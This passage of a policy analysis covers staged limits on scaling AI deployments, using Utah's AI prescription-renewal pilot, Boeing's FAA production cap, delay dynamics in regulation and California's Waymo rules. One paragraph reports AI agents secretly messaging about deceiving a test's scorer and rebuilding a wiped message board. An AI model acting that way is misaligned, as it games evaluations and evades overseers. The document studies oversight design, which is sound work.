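| Review before a prescription goes out | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | Hundreds of cases, each reviewed by two doctors |
| Standard for moving on | The office's approval, with no stated score | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
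| Review afterwards | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | The next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term sampling | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's 95 percent threshold is looser than Legion's 98 percent, even though starting a new treatment is riskier than renewing an old one. But the separate rule for hard stops, which are conditions such as pregnancy that must end automated treatment, is sensible. Two good doctors can disagree about which cream to try, while overlooking a pregnancy could do lasting harm.

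How demanding this rule is depends on how many hard stops come up. If 300 cases included only 15 patients whom the system should have blocked, it could block all 15 and still have a true miss rate of nearly one in five. Testers could add simulated patients to estimate that rate better.

### Reporting and grounds for ending the pilot

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals the AI approved and denied, how often doctors agreed, user complaints, observations from the company's doctors, and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns of. It may not learn of much, because a patient who falls ill after a bad renewal will probably go to a hospital that has no reason to contact Doctronic.

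If the company breaks its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The agreement ends if the office finds the plan inadequate. The office can also impose new safeguards, or end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The agreement has gates between its phases but no numerical trigger, so the office doesn't have to use these powers when an indicator reaches a particular value.

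For pilots like Nolla's, the state has added an automatic response. The company has to report a severe injury, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and the system immediately goes back to full review by doctors. This is a good response because patients can still get their medicine while investigators look for the cause.

### What 250 clean reviews would show

If doctors found no serious errors in the first 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, by the rule of three. A system that made a serious error in one out of 200 renewals would have about a 29 percent chance of making none in those 250 cases.

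The same rule can help a regulator decide how large the next step should be. If n clean cases lead to a stage k times as large, the expected number of serious errors in the new stage could be as high as 3/n × kn = 3k. In Utah's original design, the second phase was four times the size of the first, so as many as 12 of its 1,000 patients could have received a seriously wrong renewal. Doctors would review those cases afterwards, perhaps in time to correct some of them. If the second phase had been only twice the size of the first, the number of wrong renewals could have been as high as six.

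After 1,250 cases with no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate falls to 0.24 percent, but the third phase has no limit on its size. Over 100,000 renewals, a rate of 0.24 percent would mean 240 serious errors, and doctors who reviewed 10 percent of cases would see about 24 of them. The true rate could be far lower, but the regulator wouldn't know that from the first two phases, which is a good reason to limit growth in the third phase too.

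### The first five months

The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither its report nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

| What the AI did | What doctors thought | Requests out of 1,000 |
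|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | The first doctor agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
| | The first doctor wanted more information, but a second thought renewal was appropriate | 43 |
| | Both doctors wanted more information | 22 |
| Passed the request to a doctor (28%) | The doctor agreed that this was necessary (69% of these) | 193 |
| | The doctor thought it was overly cautious (31% of these) | 87 |

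The reliability of these figures depends on the sample size. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 91 percent agreement rate would run from about 84 to 95 percent if the AI had recommended 100 renewals, and from about 87 to 94 percent if it had recommended 250.

Counting the second doctor's opinion raises agreement from 91 to 97 percent, but the second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so approval from either doctor counted as agreement. If second doctors had reviewed every recommended renewal and been as strict as the first, they would also have questioned about 9 percent, including some that the first had accepted. Both doctors would then have approved only about 85 percent.

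On the same assumption, the two doctors would have disagreed with each other about 12 percent of the time. This fits the state's finding, presented to the Medical Licensing Board in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If doctors reviewing Legion's cases differ as often as Doctronic's did, a human doctor couldn't meet Legion's 98 percent standard either, though Legion's narrower list of drugs may produce fewer disagreements. A regulator should measure how often doctors agree with each other before it sets a standard for the AI.

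Agreement is also limited evidence of safety because the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the doctor and the AI could make the same mistake. To catch such errors, reviewers would need to check medical records that the AI hadn't seen or follow up with patients later.

Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticized the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one and asked a third party to validate the company's data, but its presentation to the board included no findings from either.

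Outsiders have also reported on whether someone could deliberately misuse the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, mentions a third-party test that found potential weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the AI. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

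### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. Their main medical objection was that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and consider whether the dose is still right and the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks could stay on an outdated treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told reporters that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

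The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the AI has to ask about the things the board listed. They added that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to review the data with them.

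Doctors' approval of every renewal is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it doesn't resolve the board's concern about later phases, when patients will receive medicine before any doctor has looked at the case. The promise to act on missed benchmarks would also be stronger if the benchmarks had numbers.

The state changed the pilot in response to criticism. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical record before renewing any prescription. The office acknowledged that missing information matters most for long-term conditions, the kind the pilot treats. But it noted that pharmacists and online clinics already renew prescriptions without full records, and that by one estimate 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A strict requirement might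 shut out the people the pilot could help most. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and document why any patients decline.

The office also justified the softer rule by saying that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposed requiring laboratory results for three drugs that prevent clots and for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, which suggests the list had not excluded all such medicines. The memo recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the state has since removed it and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines. The office also proposed deleting terms of service in which Doctronic declared that it could not be liable for malpractice.

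Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months, although the Tribune Chronicle (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's original term ended in October. Under the state's guidance from that month, any continuation is a new decision for the office, and the guidance records no extension.

In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) reports that the state added three pilots to the wider program in October, and that officials had asked the Medical Licensing Board to help assess about 40 more proposals. Each agreement limits how fast one company can expand, but not how many such companies the state supervises at once.

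### Boeing's production cap

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has shown how a regulator can lift a limit gradually. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. Investigators traced the failure to missing bolts and to inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, as Flying's *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production* recounts. The FAA capped production of the 737 Max at 38 planes a month and has since allowed two increases:

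| Date | Planes a month | Increase | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | | The panel blowout |
| October 2025 | 42 | 11% | FAA inspectors reviewed the production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 | 12% | Boeing's quality measures stayed good at 42, and it passed another FAA review |

Sources disagree on whether a formal cap still exists. AirInsight's *737 MAX* reports that the FAA lifted it in March 2026 and now bases its oversight of Boeing on the company's performance. But FAA inspectors reviewed the production lines before the agency supported the move to 47 in May, and AviationPros describes that move as the second increase since the cap. In practice, Boeing still seems to need the agency's agreement to build faster.

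Boeing's safety and quality plan, which it prepared for the FAA after the accident, tracks six measures: the share of workers proficient at their jobs, time spent correcting faulty work from other Boeing plants, shortages of parts, hours of rework per plane in final assembly, jobs left unfinished when a plane leaves the factory, and defects found before delivery. The FAA needed leading indicators like these because crashes are too rare to show whether the factory had improved.

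Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said these measures "stayed green" while the company was building 42 planes a month, according to AirInsight (2026). Ortberg gave no values, and the FAA did not cite a number to justify the increase. The reason it gave each time was that inspectors had reviewed the production lines extensively. The process therefore had regular steps, in which Boeing held a steady rate, kept its measures green and passed a review, but the FAA used its judgment to make the final decision.

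Inspectors using their judgment can notice a problem that none of the six measures covers, and Boeing can't earn an increase just by improving its own figures. But an outsider can't check whether the FAA applied the same standard in 2026 as in 2025, or whether it gave way to a company with a long list of waiting customers. Publishing the six values and the level each had to reach would solve most of this problem and still leave the decision to inspectors.

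The case also shows why good results below a limit aren't enough to justify raising it. Boeing built far fewer than 38 planes a month for much of 2024 (Fortune, 2025), so the cap wasn't holding it back. Good results from that period would have been weak evidence of how the factory would cope with 42 a month, because shortages and rushed work tend to appear when a factory speeds up. An operator should have to reach its current limit and stay there for a while before asking for a higher one.

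Steady results at the current limit still leave some doubt about the next one. Before the final review, Boeing reduced that doubt by testing its system at a rate of 47 planes a month. A taxi company could do something similar by running its whole planned fleet for two weeks with safety drivers in the extra cars. Before the city had to allow the larger fleet, the test would show whether remote staff and depots could handle it.

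Boeing next plans to build 52 planes a month, and the Miami Herald reports that it is aiming for early 2027. Ortberg expects this increase to be harder than the move to 47 because of inventory, according to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*.

Boeing's steps of 11 or 12 percent are much smaller than the fourfold step in Utah's plan, but both make some sense. Expanding a pilot with 250 patients by 12 percent would add 30 people, and doctors would learn almost nothing from them, while quadrupling it exposes only 750 more. At Boeing, each of the five extra planes built per month will carry passengers for decades. A program that succeeds should therefore take smaller proportional steps as it grows, but Utah's plan does the opposite by setting no size limit in its last phase.

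### Regaining growth after a setback

An operator that has lost permission to grow has already shown that its system can go wrong, so it should have to provide stronger evidence of safety than an operator that has had no trouble. One way to require this is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter threshold for lifting a limit than for imposing it. As with the NRC's reactors, though, better measurements shouldn't be enough. The operator should also have to identify the cause, fix it and show that the fix works in the conditions where the fault appeared. For example, if a taxi company's cars had trouble around roadworks, a month of motorway driving without incidents shouldn't be enough to regain permission to expand.

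It doesn't always have to start from the beginning, though. Suppose an AI system renews a blood thinner for a patient with signs of internal bleeding, and the state puts every drug back under full review. If investigators find that the system asked the wrong questions about bleeding, the other drug groups could return to their earlier phase once the state confirms that they don't share the fault. The blood thinners would need another 250 reviewed prescriptions with the new questions. Investigators should make this decision, since the company has an interest in describing every fault as narrow.

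A major software change raises the same problem even when nothing has gone wrong, because the earlier cases tested a different version. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had found many of its escalations overly cautious. But TechTarget reports that the state, in its data sheet, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. TechTarget also cites Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, who warned that once a system is in use, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

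Repeating all 250 reviews after every update would be slow, and most of them would cover requests that both versions handle the same way. The company could instead run the old and new versions on the same requests and have doctors review every case that the old version escalates and the new one approves. In the first five months, the AI escalated 280 of every 1,000 requests, and doctors thought 193 of those needed a human. If the new version approved 100 of the 280, doctors would check only those 100 and quickly find out how many were among the 193.

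## Delay and oscillation

When a regulator freezes a fleet, the crashes that prompted the decision are already weeks or months old. The fleet has kept growing since then, and its software may have changed. If the lag is long enough, a regulator can tighten limits too late, keep tightening them after the problem has gone, and then loosen them just as the next one begins.

### Where the time goes

Before a deployment changes in response to a fault, harm has to appear, somebody has to report it, somebody has to judge what it means, and somebody has to act. Suppose a faulty update doubles the incident rate of the large fleet, which drives 10 million miles a month, and the city waits for investigators before it restricts anything:

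| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Enough incidents occur to cross the threshold | 1.5 months |
| Reporting | The operator files its figures and the city checks them | 1 month |
| Judgment | Investigators look for the cause | 2 months |
| Action | The city issues an order and the operator carries it out | 1.5 months |

Liu defines observational lag as the time until effects become reliably visible, which here is the first two and a half months. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a new enforceable duty, a formal review or funded help. By that definition, institutional lag would end when the city opened its investigation, although the fleet would keep growing for another three and a half months. Someone designing a trigger should measure the delay until the system or its scale changes.

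Liu also describes distributive lag, the time until support reaches the people a technology has hurt. If an AI system wrongly rejects benefit claims, this lag lasts until the claimants get their money, which may be long after the agency has switched the system off. Coverage matters as well as speed. If only a few operators report crashes, a regulator that responds to every report within a week will still miss the other operators' crashes.

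Interpreting a signal can take longer than receiving it. When OpenAI agents exchanged messages about deceiving a test's scorer, engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). The engineers worked inside the company, so slow reporting to an outside regulator can't explain the two-month delay. A response can also leave the cause of the problem in place. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

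Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They are concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a developer starts on the next system before anyone has resolved serious findings about the last one. They don't claim that any ratio of build time to checking time is safe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a similar mismatch control lag, in which important changes to a system come faster than people can assess and respond to them. If the taxi company updates its software every six weeks and the city takes six months to respond, the investigators' findings will concern a version about four updates old. But safeguards won't necessarily fail when there is control lag, because existing restrictions may already cover a change, or the developer may hold it back until the assessment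 is done, as a gate would require.

### Growth during the delay

A deployment that grows by a fraction g each month becomes (1 + g)ᴰ times as large over a delay of D months. At 10 percent monthly growth and a six-month delay, this factor is 1.1⁶, or about 1.77, so a fleet of 1,000 cars would grow to about 1,770 before anyone restricted it.

| Monthly growth | Size after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
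|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.16 times | 1.34 times | 1.80 times |
| 10% | 1.33 times | 1.77 times | 3.14 times |
| 20% | 1.73 times | 2.99 times | 8.92 times |

A freeze at that point would hold the fleet at 1,770 cars, and the operator would have to withdraw 44 percent of them to get back to 1,000. Growth also increases the harm done before the freeze. If the fault causes one extra injury a month in a fleet of 1,000, it causes six over six months if the fleet stays that size and about eight if it grows to 1,770.

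The city can compensate by setting a lower threshold. If it can't accept more than 20 incidents a month, and incidents rise in proportion to the fleet, it has to start responding at about 11. But a fleet that averages 8 incidents a month reaches 11 by chance in about 18 percent of months. Limiting growth may be better than having so many false alarms. If growth were capped at 3 percent a month, the fleet would grow by only 19 percent during the same six-month delay.

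### How a late correction overshoots

A regulator who relies on old figures responds too weakly while a problem is growing, and can later respond too strongly by continuing to correct the problem after it has shrunk.

Suppose a fleet has 100 more cars than it can run safely. The city estimates the excess from figures that are D months old, and orders cuts in proportion to that estimate. If u is the true excess and b is the rate of correction, then

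du/dt = −b u(t − D)

With b = 0.5 per month, the city removes cars at a monthly rate of half the excess it sees. If u is negative, the fleet is smaller than it needs to be, and the city lets it grow by the same rule.

How the excess behaves depends only on b multiplied by D. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives the results for b = 1. If bD is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the excess shrinks to zero without overshooting. If bD is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the excess swings above and below zero, but the swings die out. Beyond π/2, the swings grow. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) states the 1/e condition with the correction rate b shown explicitly.

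Both limits follow from trying the solution u = e^(λt), which turns the equation into λ = −b e^(−λD). A smooth return requires λ to be a negative real number. Substituting λ = −x/D gives bD = x e^(−x), so bD can be at most 1/e, which it reaches at x = 1. Swings of constant size require λ to be imaginary. Substituting λ = iω gives cos(ωD) = 0 and ω = b sin(ωD), so ω = b, and the smallest possible value of bD is π/2. At that value, a full cycle lasts 2π/b, which is four times the delay.

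For b = 0.5 a month, swings begin once the delay exceeds 0.74 months, or about three weeks. The critical delay is 3.1 months, and the cycle there lasts 12.6 months. If the city sees an excess of 100 cars throughout the first D months, the equation gives these results:

| Delay | bD | First overshoot | Next peak | Later swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 0.25 | None | None | None |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 4 cars too few | Less than 1 too many | Die out quickly |
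| 2 months | 1.0 | 50 too few | 24 too many | Die out slowly |
| 3.1 months | 1.57 | 107 too few | 107 too many | Stay the same size |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 150 too few | 208 too many | Grow |

In the 3.1-month case, the true excess reaches zero after two months, but the city still sees 100 extra cars and keeps removing 50 a month. It doesn't see the excess reach zero until more than five months in, when the fleet is already 107 cars too small. Because its figures are out of date, it then makes the opposite mistake and keeps adding cars after the shortage has ended.

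Stronger correction shortens the critical delay. Doubling b to 1.0 halves it to 1.6 months. A city with a six-month delay could correct at most 6 percent of the excess a month to avoid overshoot, and a third of the excess would remain after a year. The critical delay is also shorter if the excess would grow without correction. With growth of 10 percent a month, the limit for b = 0.5 falls from 3.1 to 2.8 months.

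Real delays vary, and this can help. If delays follow an exponential distribution, with most reports arriving early and a few very late, swings begin at a shorter average delay (half a month for b = 0.5). But they always die out, because the regulator learns of changes from the early reports.

The city in this example could also avoid most of the overshoot by subtracting the cars it has already ordered off the road from the old estimate before ordering more off. Keeping a record of those orders takes little effort. This works less well when the city can't predict the effect of its orders, for example when it has required new software and doesn't yet know how much safer the cars have become.

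### Companies that respond to enforcement

Companies also change their behavior in response to the regulator, and Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models what this does. Members of a population choose between conforming and "radical" behavior, which pays more but risks punishment. An institution punishes more often when it sees more radicals, but its figures are out of date. If x is the radical share of the population, then

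dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t − D))]

Here a is the extra benefit of radical behavior, C is the cost of punishment, and p is the chance of punishment. That chance rises along an S-shaped curve around a threshold, and a number k sets how sharply it rises. The radical share is steady at the value x* where the expected punishment cancels the benefit, so that p = a/C. Near that point, the model reduces to the delay equation above, and the critical delay is

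D = π / [2 k a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)]

With a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and a threshold of 0.72, the steady share is about 0.63 and the critical delay is about 0.47 in the model's time units. Doubling k to 20 reduces the critical delay to about 0.25. An institution that switches abruptly from tolerance to punishment therefore has about half as much time to act as one that changes more gradually.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six connected communities for 500 steps, with 50 runs for each condition. Agents with a fixed policy ignored enforcement. Reactive agents responded only to the latest signal and had no memory. Learning agents also remembered how past behavior had paid off. The table shows the share of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway":

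| Delay in steps | Fixed policy | Learning | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 18% | 80% |
| 8 | 0% | 32% | 96% |
| 14 | 0% | 50% | 96% |
| 20 | 0% | 66% | 96% |

A run counts as "runaway" if the radical share rose above 40 percent at any point in its second half. The term overstates the severity of these runs, because their average share over that half never exceeded 30 percent, so the population was going through large but limited swings. The figures also depend on the cutoff. At a delay of 20, the share of runaway runs among reactive agents falls from 100 percent with a cutoff of 30 percent to 64 percent with a cutoff of 50 percent. The order of the three groups stayed the same at every cutoff Itkin tried.

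The reactive agents took more risks whenever enforcement looked weak. By the time punishment arrived, many of them were behaving radically, so the institution cracked down, and the cycle began again. Learning agents remembered past punishment, which made them slower to exploit a lull in enforcement. Itkin also let the regulator learn, which reduced runaway runs from 32 to 20 percent, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

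The closest real equivalent might be a company that orders cautious driving when inspectors are active and faster trips when they aren't. If the company instead fixes a fault permanently, its behavior no longer depends on recent enforcement, so this kind of cycle can't start. Regulators therefore have a reason to prefer lasting engineering changes to temporary caution.

Itkin calls the equation "a caricature, not a forecast", and regulators shouldn't base permits on its numbers. A step in the simulation doesn't correspond to a week or a month. A real regulator may deal with three large companies rather than 240 agents, and it can talk to them, inspect them and see their plans. Itkin also cites earlier work on a different class of models in which delay doesn't disturb the balance. Still, the results make it plausible that delay alone can produce cycles, without any coordination or change outside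 the system.

More accurate measurement wouldn't necessarily prevent oscillations. In a companion paper, *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026), mistakes about whom to punish made enforcement worse by about the same amount at every delay, but didn't change the delay at which instability began. In practice, measurement error and delay are harder to separate, because averaging a small fleet's figures over ten months reduces chance variation but leaves a city with out-of-date figures.

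### Separate thresholds for starting and lifting a limit

Hysteresis, which means setting a stricter threshold for lifting a limit than for imposing it, is a good way to reduce switching caused by chance variation. Suppose the large fleet has become less safe and now averages 14 incidents a month, just under its freeze threshold of 15. By chance, the monthly count will reach 15 or more in 43 percent of months. If the freeze lifts whenever the count is below 15, the fleet switches between frozen and free about every two months. If the count has to fall to 10 or fewer, the fleet switches about every four months.

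The drawback is that the fleet spends 71 percent of its time frozen instead of 43 percent, which seems acceptable when its incident rate is nearly twice its normal level. A fleet that still averages 8 incidents is barely affected, since a false freeze lasts 1.2 months on average instead of 1.0.

Hysteresis is less effective against swings caused by delay. The best evidence is from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments tied restrictions to hospital figures. Most of this evidence comes from simulations of a disease that spreads by itself, so it is more useful for timing triggers than for estimating how much harm an AI system would do.

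*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) is an Imperial College report that informed British policy. It simulated separate "on" and "off" triggers for restrictions. In one example, social distancing and school closures began when Britain had more than 100 new intensive-care cases in a week and ended when it had fewer than 50. Infections rose again after each relaxation, and the restrictions were in force for about two-thirds of the time.

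The report also varied both triggers for a virus that each infected person passes to 2.4 others on average. These are the results over two years with all the restrictions it considered:

| Weekly intensive-care cases that start restrictions | Deaths if they end at 75% of that level | Deaths if they end at 25% | Peak intensive-care beds | Share of time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11,000 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
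| 200 | 30,000 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 400 | 51,000 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

Waiting for cases to fall further before lifting restrictions reduced deaths by 20 to 24 percent. Each period of restriction lasted longer, but neither the share of time under restrictions nor the peak demand for beds changed. The peak depends on how many people are already infected when restrictions begin, and restrictions take two to three weeks to affect hospitals. Starting restrictions at 60 cases instead of 400 reduced deaths by 78 percent and peak demand by three-quarters, and increased the share of time under restrictions by only 7 percentage points.

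A designer who can improve only one threshold should therefore usually start with the one that imposes the limit. This matters most for harms that spread, such as a fault that one AI agent passes to others. Taxi crashes don't cause more taxi crashes, so acting late leads to less additional harm.

A lifting threshold may need to be strict to prevent repeated cycles. *Rescinding Community Mitigation Strategies in an Influenza Pandemic* simulated restrictions that began at 10 new cases and ended at 3. Despite that gap, the simulated communities went through an average of 3.2 to 5.8 cycles, depending on the severity of the epidemic and the type of restriction. Waiting for zero cases controlled infections about as well as never lifting restrictions. When a community lifted them at 3 cases and never brought them back, the second peak was ten times as high as the first.

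A large AI deployment will probably never have zero incidents, so the nearest equivalent is evidence that the operator has removed the cause. A gap between the thresholds for imposing and lifting limits doesn't help if the indicator misses the problem. *Modelling COVID-19 contagion* simulated a national lockdown that began when daily cases reached 2,240 and ended when they fell to 896. In the simulation, two short lockdowns totaling 19 days controlled the epidemic in England as a whole, but Leicester still had an outbreak. A citywide crash rate could similarly hide a problem around roadworks.

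### Earlier signals and smaller steps

The bank capital example showed the problem with tying a required response to a lagging indicator. An earlier indicator shortens the delay, so it helps with both growth and overshoot. Austin, Texas, tested this idea when it built a COVID-19 alert system around daily hospital admissions.

*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) explains why the city tracked hospital admissions instead of deaths or case counts. Deaths occur weeks after infection. Case counts can change earlier than admissions, but they also rise and fall with the amount of testing. Admissions gave the clearest early sign of a coming surge. The system had four stages, from blue to red, and moved to a stricter one when the seven-day average passed 10, 20 or 120 admissions a day.

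The researchers ran 300 simulations of the year from October 2020 and compared this system with several others:

| System | Indicator | Typical days in the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | Hospital admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Austin, two stages | Hospital admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| Thresholds used in France | Share of intensive-care beds in use | 39 | 38% |
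| Thresholds from Harvard | New cases | 42 | 0% |

The French thresholds produced more days of the strictest measures than Austin's and a much higher chance of running out of beds. This is consistent with the delay equation, because patients fill intensive-care beds after they enter the hospital, which makes bed use a late indicator. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the indicator, because Yang and colleagues chose Austin's thresholds to suit Austin, while the French and Harvard thresholds came from elsewhere. With the same admissions data, a red-stage threshold of 200 admissions a day instead of 120 gave a 20 percent chance of running out of beds.

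The two-stage system had only the yellow and red stages. Without a moderate orange stage between them, it went to red at 90 admissions a day, and the typical simulation spent 65 days there instead of 14. For an AI deployment, slower growth or a limit on night driving could serve as the orange stage. Itkin found a similar benefit from gradual enforcement. At a delay of 15 steps, 16 percent of runs with learning agents were runaway when the institution responded gradually, compared with 64 percent when it responded most sharply.

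A gradual response is slow, however, and a moderate restriction may be too weak for a serious fault. A gradual response is better suited to a rising rate of minor crashes than to software that fails to detect pedestrians. When the city learns of a fault like that, it should restrict the affected cars immediately.

Smoothing also adds delay. Austin's seven-day average made false alarms less likely, but it described admissions from about three days earlier on average. That trade-off was worthwhile for a disease that hospitals reported on every day. A twelve-month average would be about six months out of date, which is as long as the entire delay in the taxi example, before counting any delay in reporting.

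### Minimum hold times

After changing a limit, a regulator needs to wait long enough to see its effect. Yang and colleagues' design had no hysteresis, because it used the same threshold for moving up and down, but it required at least two weeks in each stage. In many simulations that reached red, the system returned to orange as soon as the two weeks ended.

A hold time shorter than the delay gives little protection. When Austin moved to red on December 23, 2020, the number of intensive-care patients kept rising until January 12, almost three weeks later. An official who checked the count after one week might have concluded that the restrictions had failed. If an AI regulator's figures take three months to reflect a software change, the regulator should wait at least that long before relaxing a limit because the change seems to have worked.

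But a hold that also prevents tightening can make oscillation worse. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) simulated governments that could change their restrictions only once a week or once a fortnight. The longer interval led to higher peaks and wider swings, much as slower reporting did. The safest version applies the hold only to lifting a limit, so the regulator can still tighten it on any day.

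Beregi and Parag also compared three ways of deciding when to act. One imposed a lockdown above 2,500 reported cases a day and lifted it below 1,500. Another used forecasts to choose the restrictions with the lowest expected cost. The third repeated 45 days of lockdown followed by 9 days without restrictions, regardless of the data. Forecasting had the lowest cost for most delays. But once the average reporting delay reached about 10.5 to 14 days, a fixed schedule could do better, especially if every report was late by about the same amount.

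The fixed schedule had an unfair advantage because the researchers had tuned it in advance to keep infections steady. A real government wouldn't know which schedule would do this, and a badly chosen one could let the epidemic grow or impose needless restrictions. Still, the result suggests that acting on very old data can be worse than using no data.

Bin, Cheung and colleagues (2021) argue in *Post-lockdown abatement of COVID-19 by fast periodic switching* that triggers like those in the Imperial College report can create new waves, because the data are late and uncertain. They propose short fixed cycles, such as one working day followed by six days of lockdown. Officials would use data only to adjust the number of working days in each cycle slowly, based on averages over a longer period.

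For AI, the equivalent would be a preset pace of expansion, such as 5 percent a quarter, that is reviewed every year. Companies could plan around it, and no single bad month would change it. But it couldn't respond to a sudden fault, so the permit would also need a trigger for severe events.

The tolerable delay depends on how fast the problem grows. With a nearly uniform delay of 21 days, Beregi and Parag's forecasting method let simulated COVID-19 infections peak at 100 to 1,000 times the target. For Ebola, which takes more than twice as long to pass from one person to the next, the peak was only four or five times the target. A six-month delay might be tolerable for an AI scan reader that a few hospitals adopt each year, but it would be far too long for a chatbot feature released to all users overnight.

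### Cutting fast and restoring slowly

A regulator can respond quickly to danger without causing repeated swings if it restores growth more slowly than it cuts. In the earlier example with a delay of 3.1 months, the city cut and restored at the same rate of 0.5 a month, and the swings never died out. If it still cuts at 0.5 but restores at 0.1, the fleet falls to the same low point, 107 cars too few, after about five months. It then returns to the right size without overshooting again, because 0.1 × 3.1 is 0.31, below the limit of 0.37.

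This doesn't prevent the first overshoot, and recovery is slow. A year after the cuts began, the fleet would still be about 50 cars smaller than it could safely be. Passengers would have fewer rides, and if the cars were safer than human drivers, there would be more injuries. The city could make the first overshoot smaller by keeping count of the cuts it has already ordered.

Restoring the fleet slowly also means preventing the operator from making up the growth it missed. If a fleet was due to add 50 cars a month and is frozen for four months, the company will want to add 200 when the freeze ends. All 200 would be on the road before there was enough data to judge the safety of the first 50. The permit should let the fleet grow from its frozen size at no more than the old monthly pace.

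Austin's actual winter roughly followed this pattern. Hospitals had lowered their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200 in October, and the researchers found that the orange and red stages should begin earlier. To avoid undermining public trust, the city waited until admissions were rising to announce the new thresholds, but it announced them before admissions had crossed them. The city then spent 48 days in red and 32 in orange before returning to yellow in March.

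The number of intensive-care patients peaked just under 200, so close to the limit that there was no room for a slower response. By late March, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas. Yang and colleagues partly credit the alert system, though the county may have differed from the rest of the state in other ways. *Quantifying the impact of COVID-19 control measures using a Bayesian model* recommends that anyone using such a trigger monitor as quickly as possible and track people's contacts as well as the resulting cases. For a driverless fleet, that would mean tracking how the cars drive after each restriction or update, without waiting for the next quarter's crashes.

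## California's limits on Waymo in 2026

In 2026 California had to decide how far to restrict Waymo's driverless fleet, which was much safer than human drivers on average but kept driving into freeway construction zones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless fleets on April 28. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, began bringing them back in late July, and stopped them again in November, when the DMV called the rides an imminent hazard.

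### The rules California adopted in April

Before a company can offer driverless rides to the public, it has to test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one. The rules announced in the California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

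Fifty thousand miles of driving provides very little evidence about safety. A typical driver would have an 83 percent chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, based on Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A company with no injury crashes in 50,000 miles could still have a true rate of 60 per million, about 16 times the benchmark, by the rule of three.

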